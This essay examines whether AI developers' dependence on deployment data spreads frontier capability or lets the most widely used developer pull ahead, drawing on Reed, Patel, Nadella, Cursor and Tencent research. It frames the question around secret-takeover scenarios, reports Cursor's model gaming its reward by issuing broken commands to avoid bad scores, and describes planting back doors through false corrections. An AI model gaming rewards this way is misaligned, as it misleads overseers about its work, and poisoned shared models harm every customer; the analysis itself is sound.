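# Does dependence on deployment data concentrate or disperse frontier AI capability?

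## What deployment data is and how it reaches a model

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose AI models, which other firms use to write code, answer complaints and keep accounts. Some writers think AI systems will master most jobs only by learning from that work as it happens, because accountants and site managers never wrote down most of what they know. If these writers are right, capability might spread, since many firms hold the data. But if one developer has far more users than the rest, the need for this data could put it further ahead.

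The question grew out of an argument about takeover. In the best-known stories of fast AI progress, one developer automates its own AI research, improves its models in private and leaves everyone else behind before outsiders notice. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) cites AI 2027, a scenario in which fully automating coding leads within a year to systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task". Part of this is already under way. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March, although humans remain central to the research. Reed replies that models can't practise most jobs inside a sealed data centre, so progress must pass through the wider economy. That would make a secret takeover harder, but one company could still pull ahead openly.

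### The records a job leaves behind

Deployment data means records of an AI system doing real work for users: their requests, the system's actions, the users' corrections, and whether the work succeeded. For example, a building-supplies wholesaler might run an accounts agent on a developer's model. An agent is an AI system that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. A garage sends an invoice for repairing a delivery van, and the agent files it under "vehicles", the account for vans the company has bought, although a repair is a running cost. A clerk moves the invoice to "vehicle repairs" and charges it to the Leeds depot, because this wholesaler likes each depot to carry the cost of its own vans.

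| Kind of record | In the invoice case | Who has it first |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The instruction to file the invoice, with the scanned page | The wholesaler and the developer |
| Record of actions (a "trace") | The agent reads the scan, looks up the garage, searches the ledger, picks "vehicles" | Whoever runs the software around the model; the developer sees what passes through the model |
| Rating | A thumbs-down, if the clerk bothers | Whoever built the button |
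| Correction | The clerk's two changes | The wholesaler's accounting system |
| Outcome | The garage gets its money; the auditor accepts the accounts | The wholesaler, some of it months later |

These records vary widely in how useful they are for training a model. Requests are plentiful, but they only show what people want done. A rating adds one bit of information, whether the result was good or bad. A correction contains the right answer. In coding, outcomes are often the best evidence of all, since a change that a team merges and keeps has probably passed several people's scrutiny. In accounts, outcomes can be uninformative. The garage gets paid whichever account the agent files its invoice under, so payment is no evidence that the agent chose the right one. The clerk's correction is the useful record, but it is stored in the wholesaler's own software, where the developer may never see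 it.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a typical setup in which the servers that train a model have no access to the environments where customers use it. The information that does come back is text about errors and results, with no score attached, and most of the experience from deployment goes unused.

### From the record to the model

Companies already use these records to improve performance in several ways, the cheapest of which doesn't change the model. Someone reads the traces, looks for points where users repeatedly intervene, and changes the surrounding software. IBTimes UK's *Advitya Chhabra Is Working on the Problem AI Agents Keep Repeating*, a rather promotional profile of a start-up founder, gives an example from accounting. If users repeatedly ask the same clarifying question before the agent produces anything useful, the software can supply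 the missing context earlier. For the wholesaler, this might mean adding one line of instruction about van repairs, which would work by the next morning but only for the wholesaler.

A failure can also become a test. The developer writes an invoice much like the garage's, attaches the right answer, and runs every new model against it. Adding a mock ledger for the model to work in and a rule for scoring the result turns the test into a training environment, where the model practises by trial and error. Developers buy these environments in bulk. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies building environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Reed cites an account by one supplier, Mechanize, in which an engineer spends a week patching one failure seen in a frontier model. That is slow, but the developer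 never needs the wholesaler's actual invoice, only knowledge of what sort of thing goes wrong.

Training on preferred answers uses the records more directly. In the familiar version, people compare answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they liked. A correction allows something stronger, because the user has supplied the answer herself. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, built such a system for code completion at Tencent Cloud. They write *C*₀ for the situation the agent faces, *C*₁ for its first proposal and *C*ₙ for what the user finally leaves in place. Training then adjusts the weights θ (the numbers in which the model stores what it has learned) to minimise

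E[dist(Agent_θ(*C*₀), *C*ₙ)],

the average distance between what the agent produces from the starting point and what the user ended up with. In the invoice case *C*₀ is the scan and the ledger, *C*₁ is "vehicles", and *C*ₙ is "vehicle repairs, Leeds depot".

To obtain *C*ₙ, Tencent's software records the code just before and after the cursor, tracks what is written between them, and saves the result once the user moves on. A second model trims it to the piece the agent should have suggested at that moment. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Tencent is reporting on its own product, but acceptance by working programmers is a better measure than most benchmarks. Dong and colleagues think the method would suit any job in which a user is responsible for the result, but they tested it on code completion, where the correction appears in the same file, often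 within moments. Corrections may be harder to capture in other jobs, such as when a clerk corrects an invoice at the end of the month in a different program.

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for what the model does, not a correct answer. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, does this with live users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version of its Composer model, collects billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests whether anything got worse, and releases the updated model. The cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the measure of agent edits that persisted in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up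 messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many cycles produced these modest gains.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. Cursor at first threw out examples that contained an invalid command to another program, so the model began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the bad score. Later it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. An accounts agent that loses a point whenever a clerk moves an invoice might well learn to leave the awkward invoices for the clerk. The signal is also noisy, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches to make progress, so correcting the entry for one van repair would have almost no effect.

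Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is routine in AI development, but using it to train a model on what deployed agents have learned is newer and remains a research method. *Online Experiential Learning* describes a process that extracts lessons from a deployed model's runs, trains them into its weights, and redeploys the improved model to gather better runs. For the wholesaler's agent, the extracted lesson might be a sentence about repairs and purchases, and after training the model would behave as though it had just read that sentence.

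### Continual learning at the end of 2026

The wholesaler would like an agent that, after being corrected once about a van repair, keeps getting it right, as a new employee would. Researchers call this kind of lasting improvement from experience after release continual learning. Today's models adapt within a session, but they lose what they picked up from examples in one conversation before the next begins. A model's weights stay fixed after deployment, as MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains. Products that seem to remember their users keep notes in a separate database and look them up.

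The obvious remedy is to keep training the model, but this causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned before. This happens because a network's knowledge is spread across the same weights that new training changes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the usual workarounds. Developers can mix old material in with the new, or leave the main model unchanged and train a small set of extra weights on top. The extra weights work well for small adjustments but poorly for large new skills.

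How much this matters depends on how much a model can learn from notes. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, compares notes to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt and then handing written instructions to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, finds this less convincing because an AI system can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes, build its own tools and retry as often as anyone likes. Mowshowitz surely has the better case for the van repair, since a one-line rule covers it. Sensing that a supplier has begun to pad its bills is more like playing the saxophone, which is hard to teach through written instructions.

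Research on changing the weights themselves has moved quickly. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) proposed treating a model as a set of nested learning problems to reduce forgetting. The follow-up, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026), describes a model that holds new information in short-term components while awake. While asleep, it takes no input, moves that information into fresh parameters to avoid overwriting the old ones, and then trains on practice examples it generates. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model learned a series of unfamiliar languages with almost no loss on the earlier ones. The article, published in November 2026, still describes a commercial release as uncertain.

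Other work is closer to what the wholesaler wants but less mature. *CLaaS* (2026) proposes a service that updates a model's weights from single runs during deployment and reloads them while the agent is in use. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and train further) edited some of its own weights. The best edit gained 6.6 percentage points on maths problems, but every session restarted from the original weights, so nothing accumulated, and no independent team had replicated the result.

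Cursor's five-hour cycle blurs the boundary. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, says developers in that scenario add a training run every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of on-the-job data. Cursor already does something like this for coding, on a shorter cycle. But its model improves from a huge number of interactions, while an employee improves from one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks the difference is one of degree. He says models learn less from each update and are worse at judging their own work, but they are improving at both.

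### Learning for one user and learning for all

The clerk made two changes. Treating a repair as a running cost is right at nearly every firm, but the rule about the Leeds depot is specific to the wholesaler and would be a mistake almost anywhere else. Within-user learning, which is improvement for one user or firm from its own past use, should therefore include both changes, while across-user learning, which is improvement for every user from all users' data, should include only the one about the repair.

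Within-user learning is the easier of the two to sell because an agent can keep what it learns in notes, without new weights. Wang (2026) points out in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* that an agent can learn where to find useful information, which tool to choose or how to check that a task is finished. When notes are not enough, a firm can train a weight fork, a separate copy of a model's weights updated on the firm's own data. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 on Trajectory, an 18-person start-up whose customers connect an open-weight model to their working applications and let the platform retrain it on the feedback. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, uses the platform to teach models the fine points of contract analysis.

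Across-user learning is also in commercial use, at least for code. Cursor trains a single Composer model on many users' responses, and Dong and colleagues found that a model trained on edits by Tencent Cloud's own developers also improved for outside users.

Suppose a clerk at a wholesaler moves an invoice that an agent misfiled, and her correction is to help a bakery chain's agent file van repairs correctly. The wholesaler's software has to capture her change and link it to the agent's original choice. The record has to reach the developer, which depends on the contract. A person or program has to separate the general rule from habits specific to that depot. Training has to turn this correction and many like it into changed weights without damaging other skills, and the developer has to release the result. If the wholesaler trained its own fork, someone must also merge that fork back into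 the shared model, which Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* concedes may be the harder technical problem. If the bakery chain rents its model from a different developer, the correction doesn't help unless that developer finds the same lesson elsewhere.

### Two kinds of dispersal

Capability can spread among developers, so that several have models of about the same strength. It can also spread from developers to customers, so that the wholesaler or a law firm has something valuable that its supplier lacks. Either can happen without the other, though people often call both "diffusion".

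Five developers might stay level for years while every customer rents their models and hands over its corrections. A customer could switch supplier whenever it liked, which is worth something, but it would have no capability of its own. Alternatively, one developer might be far ahead in general ability while thousands of firms keep their corrections to themselves and train forks that beat its model at their own work. Cursor, which began by building a product on other developers' models, is a partial case. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that its Composer 2.5 beat GPT-5.5 at lower reasoning settings on an index of coding agents, at $0.44 a task in its fast mode, against $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. That index measures one skill, in the field where feedback is easiest to collect.

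Much depends on where the adapted model is kept. A firm that retrains an open-weight model can keep the result and run it on any machine it chooses. Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models with small add-on weights through its Vertex AI platform, but those weights are useless without the underlying model, which Google keeps.

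## The case that needing data from everywhere spreads capability

A wholesaler's clerk knows that van repairs go to the Leeds depot, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic does. If models can learn to do her job well only by learning what people like her know, developers will depend on thousands of ordinary firms, and those firms might end up with a share of the capability. Reed gives the fullest argument that developers depend on these firms, but he says much less about why capability would then spread, which is the weaker half of the case.

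### Why the data would have to come from deployment

Reed thinks that over the last few years models have become good at whatever developers let them practise, rather than gaining a general intelligence that applies to everything. He points to how uneven their abilities are. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to practise law, and can still lose at noughts and crosses. He accepts that reinforcement learning may carry over to new tasks better than he thinks, but he has seen no compelling evidence of it after more than a year of heavy use.

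Reed's next premise is that developers lack the data for models to practise most jobs. The internet has plenty of writing about work but few records of anyone doing it. He compares training on this material to training AlphaZero, a game-playing system, on chess commentary instead of chess games. Coding is the exception, because the text of a program is the work itself, and he thinks this is one reason AI improved at coding first. Outsiders can't inspect what developers have collected or bought, so his claim about their data is, as he says, "partly a guess".

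One objection is that better learning methods might reduce the need for data, since people learn a trade from far fewer examples than a model needs. Reed doubts this, citing researchers who credit most past efficiency gains to better data rather than better algorithms. His main answer is that learning ten times as much from each record gains nothing if no records of a job exist.

This premise looks like the weakest of the five, because the relevant data rarely amount to zero. A newly qualified accountant with textbook knowledge but no experience of the wholesaler's ledger learns the house rules in a few weeks. A model that learned as she does would still need a few weeks of contact with the wholesaler, but no more. Reed would then be right that deployment is necessary but wrong about how much of it a developer needs. Many developers could meet such a small requirement, which affects who ends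 up ahead.

Reed's fourth premise is that developers can't simulate the missing practice. One reason is that a system practising inside a data centre needs a measure of its improvement, and automatic marking is unreliable even in coding. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark. A system trained against such a grader would partly be learning to produce solutions that the grader accepts but maintainers would reject. The title of Reed's essay refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

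Reed admits that his other reason is more speculative. He argues that the right answer to some tasks depends on what other people want, which they reveal only by choosing. Suppose a bakery chain asks an agent to design and price a new loaf. Nobody has a record of whether customers will pay £4 for it, because none of them has faced the choice. A better simulation wouldn't help, because the information doesn't exist until the loaf is on the shelf. Reed's own example is Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, and it fails within minutes of facing the other players.

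He concludes that the data for most work outside coding will come only from putting models to work across the economy. He notes that a developer could instead recreate pieces of the economy itself, for instance by building factories and hiring workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. That would be slow and very expensive.

Reed also considers a sealed-off developer that invents a learning method that lets its system master each new job almost immediately after release. He replies that nobody could tell which method was best without testing them on varied real problems. This reply seems hasty, because coding, mathematics and games already supply varied problems, and a method that worked on all of them would probably work elsewhere.

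### How far Hayek's argument carries over

Reed calls his point about markets "Hayekian", after the economist Friedrich Hayek, though a footnote credits Ludwig von Mises with making it first. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning. He said a board of experts could not work out the best use of an economy's resources because nobody ever has all the necessary facts in one place. Experts may be able to assemble scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on what he called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". He gives the example of a shipper who earns his living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty.

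Hayek argues that such people can't simply report what they know to a central board, because the board works from statistics. Statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and a decision may depend on those details. So the board must leave the decision to the "man on the spot". He needs only a little information from elsewhere, and prices supply it. If a source of tin is lost, the price rises and tin users everywhere use less, most of them without learning why.

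Reed's claim goes further than Hayek's. Hayek's shipper already knows about the empty hold, and the difficulty is getting that knowledge to a planner. Reed's claim is about information that nobody has until a market produces it. This is a good argument against simulation but has little bearing on concentration, because whoever runs the experiment learns the result, and a developer with agents in a million firms would be running many experiments.

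Hayek concluded that decisions must stay with local people because the statistics that reach the centre leave out local detail. A trace of an agent's work can keep that detail, as the record of the clerk's correction does by including the garage, the van and the depot, so his argument gives the dispersal view less support than it seems to. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue more generally that powerful AI turns tacit local knowledge into a form that its holder can hand over, and also lets a central office process much more of it. In Goldfarb's summary of their model, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, headquarters gains access to what local people know without having to leave the decisions to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find the early evidence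 largely consistent with this, though they also discuss conditions that still favour decentralisation.

The model Goldfarb describes is of a headquarters and its local entrepreneurs, who relate differently from a developer and its customers. If the wholesaler installs software that records how its clerks file invoices, knowledge moves from the clerks to the wholesaler and may go no further. AI could therefore concentrate knowledge inside each firm while leaving it spread across firms.

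Despite the objection, Hayek's claim that economic problems arise only because things change still holds. When a depot closes or a supplier begins to pad its bills, last year's corrections become out of date. Reed passes on a related suggestion from Herbie Bradley that the tasks themselves may change as firms adopt AI. A developer would then need new records from the wholesaler every year, which would give the wholesaler more bargaining power than if it had only an old archive to sell.

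### From scattered data to scattered capability

Reed thinks those who hold records of real economic activity have "far, far more power than they currently realise" and should use it, as he says Ukraine is doing. He singles out Europe, which has a shrinking chance of building the strongest systems but has a rich stock of data from its long history of science and industry. Yet he says only that the balance of power between developers and data-holders "might shift", and he goes on to suggest that developers may take over industries one by one.

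In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Patel asks Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, why the companies that build models won't take all the profit once their models can do days of work unaided. Nadella replies that they may suffer a "winner's curse", in which a developer does all the hard work of building a superb model and then finds that it is "one copy away" from becoming a commodity. He uses the term more loosely than auction theory does, where it refers to a bidder who wins because he overestimated what the prize was worth.

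He expects that a fairly capable open-weight model will always be available. A firm that has its own data and the software that connects a model to its work can take a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) and train it further. The wholesaler might rent a leading model for two years, keep every correction its clerks make, and then use them to train an open-weight model that files its invoices just as well for much less money. It would then have a specialized ability that rivals can't easily copy, while the developer would have paid to build the general ability underneath it.

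Nadella adds that "the argument can be made both ways". Against this view, Dylan Patel, one of his interviewers and the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen in a year from well below 40% to above 60%, even though there were more Chinese open-weight models than ever. If customers could easily switch to a copy, that margin should have come under pressure. Copies may push margins down only when the best models stop improving so fast, but they had not done so by then.

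Dwarkesh Patel describes a single model whose copies work throughout the economy, learn every job and combine what they learn. Nadella concedes that if one model saw all the data and learned continuously, it would be "game set match". He doesn't expect this, because customers already use several models, even for coding, and he doubts that one model could lead in every field, region and type of customer at once. On his account, capability stays spread out because usage is already spread out. That was true of the market when he spoke, but the need for deployment data doesn't guarantee that it will last.

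In 2026 Nadella turned to warning customers. Gray's *The Erosion of Corporate Sovereignty* quotes him as saying at the World Economic Forum that a firm is "leaking enterprise value" to a model company if it can't put its tacit knowledge into the weights of a model it controls. In June he urged firms to build a "learning loop", with private tests and in-house training on their own data, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems*. In July, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns enterprises that AI labs are stealing their know-how* (Nolan, 2026) reported his complaint that customers pay for the model's work and also hand over the knowledge that makes the model useful. These warnings suggest that owning the data isn't enough.

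Nadella also has a commercial interest. He says in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* that he wants to build the platform on which every company runs its own learning system. Javaid Sofi, writing for ProMarket, agrees with him that firms should be able to switch models easily, but notes that Nadella's advice would steer investment towards Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which gains whichever model wins.

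Dwarkesh Patel expects AI systems to become more varied once they learn from different experiences. In his predictions for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he counts fewer than five prominent AI "minds" today and says they are alike because they learned from roughly the same data. After two years in use, a model deployed in hospitals would presumably differ a good deal from one deployed in law firms. But one could still be much stronger than the other, and Patel also predicts growing returns to whoever is ahead. Copies of a single model would differ only until their developer merged what they had learned, which he expects developers to manage eventually.

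Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's case for broad automation can also sound like support for dispersal. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs. US labour productivity has grown by 1.9% a year since 1988, and they estimate that research and development accounts for about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly a fifth. A 1% increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6%, which they think is around five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. They also argue that research jobs take more than reasoning. Of fourteen tasks in a medical scientist's job, they judge that an AI system could do only six by abstract reasoning alone. By the time AI can do the whole job, they expect it to be able to do most other jobs too.

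If Erdil and Barnett are right, developers have a strong commercial reason to deploy their models widely instead of keeping them for research. They call the resulting change "diffuse", meaning that automation happens across much of the economy, but they don't address which companies would hold the capability. One developer could automate accounts departments everywhere, and the change would still be diffuse in their sense. They also don't rely on Reed's premise about data, since they expect progress to come mainly from more computing power.

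### What owners of data would need to be able to do

Developers have gathered scattered data before. Millions of people wrote the text used to train today's models, and a small number of companies ended up with the strongest models. Much of that text was public, so several developers could collect it and the writers could do little to stop them. Deployment data are mostly private, which gives the owner a chance to bargain, but a developer who obtains the data may be the only one to have them.

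Whether capability spreads therefore depends on what the data's owners can do. The wholesaler might refuse to let a developer train on its records, but this gives it power only if the developer can't learn the same thing elsewhere. The developer can learn from thousands of firms that repairs are a running cost. It can learn the Leeds depot rule only from the wholesaler, but no other customer needs that rule. An owner has power when its records are both scarce and widely useful. Ukraine's knowledge of which drones work at the front probably meets both conditions, while most firms' invoices don't.

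Firms could withhold the general lesson by acting together, but each would be tempted to share it. Dwarkesh Patel predicts that developers will subsidise customers who let models train on their work, and may keep the best models from those who refuse. If Reed is right and every firm refuses, no model learns the job, so refusal keeps capability evenly spread only by preventing anyone from having it.

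The wholesaler does better if it can train a model on its own records. To do that, it needs a good model that it is free to train, enough corrections for the model to learn from, and people who know how to train it. The wholesaler may also need to be large. Patel calculates that if learning about one company means updating all of a model's weights, running that separate version is efficient only with thousands of requests in progress at once. With a single user, it might need more than a hundred times as much computing for the same work. A model trained on the wholesaler's invoices would also spread capability to only one customer in one line of work, without bringing any other developer closer to the frontier.

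Selling the records to several developers could help keep their capabilities similar, and the wholesaler can sell the same records more than once. But a leading developer might pay more for exclusive access than the wholesaler could earn by selling to three developers, because the records are worth more to it if rivals lack them. The developer whose model the wholesaler already uses also has an advantage, since requests and parts of the traces pass through its servers. A rival would have to buy them and then work out which mistakes were peculiar to the first developer's model.

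All of this is easier when several developers have good models. The wholesaler loses little by refusing one developer's terms if another offers a comparable model, and it can get a decent price for its records if more than one developer wants them. If one model is clearly better than the rest, refusing its developer's terms may mean doing without it while competitors use it. The argument for dispersal is therefore strongest where developers are already close in capability, and it gives much less reason to expect a large lead to shrink.

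## The case that the most widely used developer pulls ahead

If one developer's model files invoices slightly better than its rivals' models do, more wholesalers will choose it. The developer then sees more clerks' corrections and uses them to train a better model, which attracts more wholesalers. This loop is called a data flywheel. If it works, the need for deployment data turns a small lead into a large one. The data start out scattered across thousands of firms, but they still accumulate with one developer because the firms send them there.

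Dwarkesh Patel makes the fullest case that the most widely used developer pulls ahead, in his August 2026 predictions for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks "the returns to being ahead will accelerate" when deployment becomes part of training. The developer with the best model gets more users, who give the model more complicated work and more feedback, which makes it smarter still. Patel argues this in a few sentences without measurements, but his argument depends on five claims that researchers could test.

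| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The best model wins the most work, and the hardest | Customers move quickly to a model that overtakes theirs | Customers split their work among several models, or stay with the one they know |
| That work yields the most useful data | Records of hard tasks improve a model more than the same number of easy ones | The useful corrections stay in customers' own software |
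| The developer may train on the data | Large firms sign contracts that allow it | Firms with the hardest work refuse |
| The gain reaches all users | A model trained on some firms' records does better at firms that supplied none | Each firm's lessons help only that firm |
| Rivals can't match the gain in time | The gap in capability widens along with the gap in usage | Rivals reach the same level within months by other means |

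### Whether the best model gets the best data

Customers seem to follow capability, at least in coding. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Satya Nadella* interview of November 2025, co-interviewer Dylan Patel pointed out that OpenAI's revenue took off once it had a coding model about as capable as Anthropic's.

But customers who move quickly to a better model can leave it just as quickly. At the end of 2024, GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, earned about $500 million a year and had no close competitor. A year later its revenue had roughly doubled, but Dylan Patel estimated that it had less than a quarter of a market worth $5–6 billion a year. Having most of the users had not kept Copilot far ahead. This is only a partial test of the flywheel, because Microsoft had the users but did not train the main models Copilot relied on, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

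Dwarkesh Patel's argument also depends on which work the best model gets. A wholesaler might let a mediocre model file invoices but trust only a very good one with the year-end accounts. The better model's developer would then have records of mistakes on work that weaker models were never given. Those records could do more to advance frontier capability than a much larger number of correctly filed invoices. Two developers with the same number of users could therefore collect data of very different value.

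However, the company that owns the product may collect more of this data than the model's developer. Nadella describes a Copilot setting called "auto", which chooses a model for each task. The owner of such a product can see all the work that passes through it, while each developer sees only the tasks sent to its own model. The owner can use that data to train its own model, as Cursor has done. The flywheel might then favour Cursor or Microsoft over the developers whose models they first relied on.

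A flywheel also can't start in an industry that hardly uses AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a scientific review that governments launched after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, cites US figures in which usage ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. The figures date from before December 2025, and usage has probably risen since. If the pattern persists, though, a developer with ten times as many users as its rival may have ten times the coding data but hardly any more records from building sites. The flywheel would then help least with the jobs for which, according to Reed, developers most need deployment data.

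Even when usage is high, the developer needs permission to train on deployment data, and Reed notes that it would have to entice customers to share it.

### From one firm's corrections to everyone's model

In the most ambitious version of the argument, which Patel put to Nadella, copies of a single model learn every job. Patel said Nadella's value comes from his thirty years of experience at Microsoft. Nadella can't copy that experience into anyone else's head, but a developer could merge what the copies had learned. Patel described the result as a feedback loop that "almost looks like a sort of intelligence explosion". Unlike the one in AI 2027, this explosion would depend on customers' work and happen in plain view.

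For the bakery chain, this would mean that a newly installed agent had already been trained on data from thousands of accounts departments. An agent from a developer with a tenth as many customers would have been trained on fewer kinds of supplier and fewer unusual invoices. How much this matters depends on how many of those invoices added something new to the training.

The developer would also have to combine the lessons safely. In his August predictions, Patel asks how it could stop users from planting back doors, which are hidden flaws that make a model misbehave when triggered. A dishonest supplier might pose as several small firms and submit hundreds of false corrections, so that the shared model learned to approve its padded bills for every customer. Patel says that almost all current techniques for making models behave well assume that a model's weights stay fixed after release. A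 developer that updated its model every day would need to keep checking both the incoming records and the model. The most widely used developer would have the most records to check, and its mistakes would affect the most customers.

It is unclear how soon models will be able to learn in this way. Bengio and colleagues describe continuous learning from user interaction as an emerging area of development. They also present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which considers all four plausible. In the two with the slowest progress, AI systems still cannot robustly learn new skills. In the next, they can learn on the job "to some extent", and in the fastest, they pick up new skills seamlessly during deployment. Patel's model that learns every job probably belongs in the fastest scenario. A slower flywheel, in which a developer collects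 records and retrains its model in batches as Cursor does, could operate in any of the four.

### Whether the lead would grow

Large developers have an advantage even if they learn nothing from their users, because they can spread the cost of training a model across more customers. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) combined this advantage with the data flywheel. It described user data as a network effect, in which each additional user helps make the model more valuable to everyone. It concluded that a few companies would probably dominate decisions about how general-purpose AI is developed and used. However, its discussion of user data did not estimate how much those data improve a model.

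The 2026 edition has no section on market concentration, but this doesn't mean it rejects the earlier view, because its scope is narrower and it focuses on risks from the most advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues do report that a small number of models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education. This shows that usage is concentrated, but the models could have become popular because their developers spent more on training them. The 2026 edition also estimates that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, a smaller gap than before. That is hard to reconcile with a strong flywheel already operating, though one based on continual learning had barely had time to start.

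Patel's prediction is stronger than the claim that user data help the leader. A network effect could keep one developer six months ahead indefinitely. The returns accelerate only if the leader's additional data improve its model by more than rivals gain from their own data, research and spending. Patel doesn't explain why they would, and he had been more doubtful about flywheels in December 2025. The prediction seems plausible for a job that keeps producing new and difficult cases, but much less so for filing van repairs, where the millionth correction probably improves the model very little.

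### The cost of holding a model back

If models learn mainly from deployment, a developer that keeps its best model private gives up what the model could have learned from customers' use. Patel's example is Mythos, which he says Anthropic had used internally since February 2026 but did not release to the public until June. A competitor that released a somewhat weaker model in February would have had four months of customers' work to learn from. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, the competitor could have made more than 500 updates in that time. A large general-purpose model might be updated far less often, but weekly updates would still total about seventeen.

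Anthropic would still have learned something during those months from its own staff's use of the model. That use would mostly have produced records of coding and AI research, and very few of work such as accounting. A developer trying to automate AI research, as in AI 2027, therefore loses little useful data by holding a model back. If Reed is right that the missing skills have to come from the wider economy, a developer loses much more by holding back, and would have a strong reason to release its most capable system.

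This could make developers less careful. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing already risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. With continual learning, it would also lose the data those customers would have produced.

But an early release also helps competitors, who can use distillation to learn from the new model. Bengio and colleagues say this can spread advanced capabilities even when a developer keeps its weights private. The developer has to decide whether it will learn more from its customers than its rivals will learn from its model.

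### What Nadella conceded

Patel asked Nadella what would happen to Microsoft if another company had the leading model by the time models could learn on the job. Nadella planned to support many models and switch between them, which would be much less useful if a single model knew how to do every job. He responded with his "game set match" concession about a model that sees all the data, but said that customers use several models and that any one model's dominance was shrinking by the day.

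He compared models to databases to explain why this variety might last. Companies use different databases for different purposes, and no single product has taken over. But a database doesn't become better at storing a hospital's records because a bank also uses it. Patel worries about products that learn from every customer, and the survival of many databases is weak evidence about those.

Nadella is more persuasive when he doubts that one model could lead everywhere at once. He still expects continual learning to create some network effects, which he calls "data liquidity". Even if these never span the whole economy, they could produce a separate winner in each field. One developer might collect most of lawyers' corrections, while another collects most of accountants'. A law firm might then have only one good supplier, even though no company would have the single model that Patel describes.

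Patel's argument also doesn't require one model to see all the data. A developer with 60% of the world's automated accounting work could pull ahead without seeing the other 40%, especially if that 40% were split among several rivals. Whether it would depends on how much the extra data improves its model, and Nadella's observation that customers use several models doesn't settle that.

### Developers that run the business themselves

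A developer that can't get enough data from an industry might start operating in it. Reed suggests that the winning move may be "to just become the deployer". A developer could buy a wholesaler and have agents do its work, rather than selling wholesalers an accounts agent. It would then see every correction and outcome, including the auditor's objections months later. It could train on these without a customer's permission, and rival developers wouldn't have access to them.

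Reed thinks OpenAI or Anthropic might take control of a series of industries, each from end to end. He cites David Oks, who argues that AI is more likely to displace workers through fully automated firms than through existing firms that adopt it. If Oks is right, the established wholesalers' data would protect them less than they might hope, because the developer could learn the job by running a competitor, even if none of them shared it.

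The drawback is that buying one wholesaler gives a developer only that wholesaler's experience. A developer would have to buy many firms to match the variety it could get from thousands of customers, and each purchase would give other firms in that industry a reason to stop using its model. In Patel's interview, Nadella makes the related point that a model company that expects to own every category won't have a business selling access to its model, and so won't become a platform that people use everywhere. A developer might avoid this problem by running businesses in only a few industries. It would gain most where firms refuse to share data and a single large company's records are varied enough to teach a model most of the job. Reed presents the idea of a developer taking over an industry this way as a possibility, and gives no example of one that has.

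### Lock-in without a lead

Patel also predicts that continual learning will make customers reluctant to change supplier. He says he can currently start a piece of software with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and finish it with Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. When he asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, how developers would make money, Amodei compared them to cloud providers, which earn high margins on similar services. Patel thinks the comparison fails for now, because cloud providers can earn those margins only while moving to a competitor is slow and expensive.

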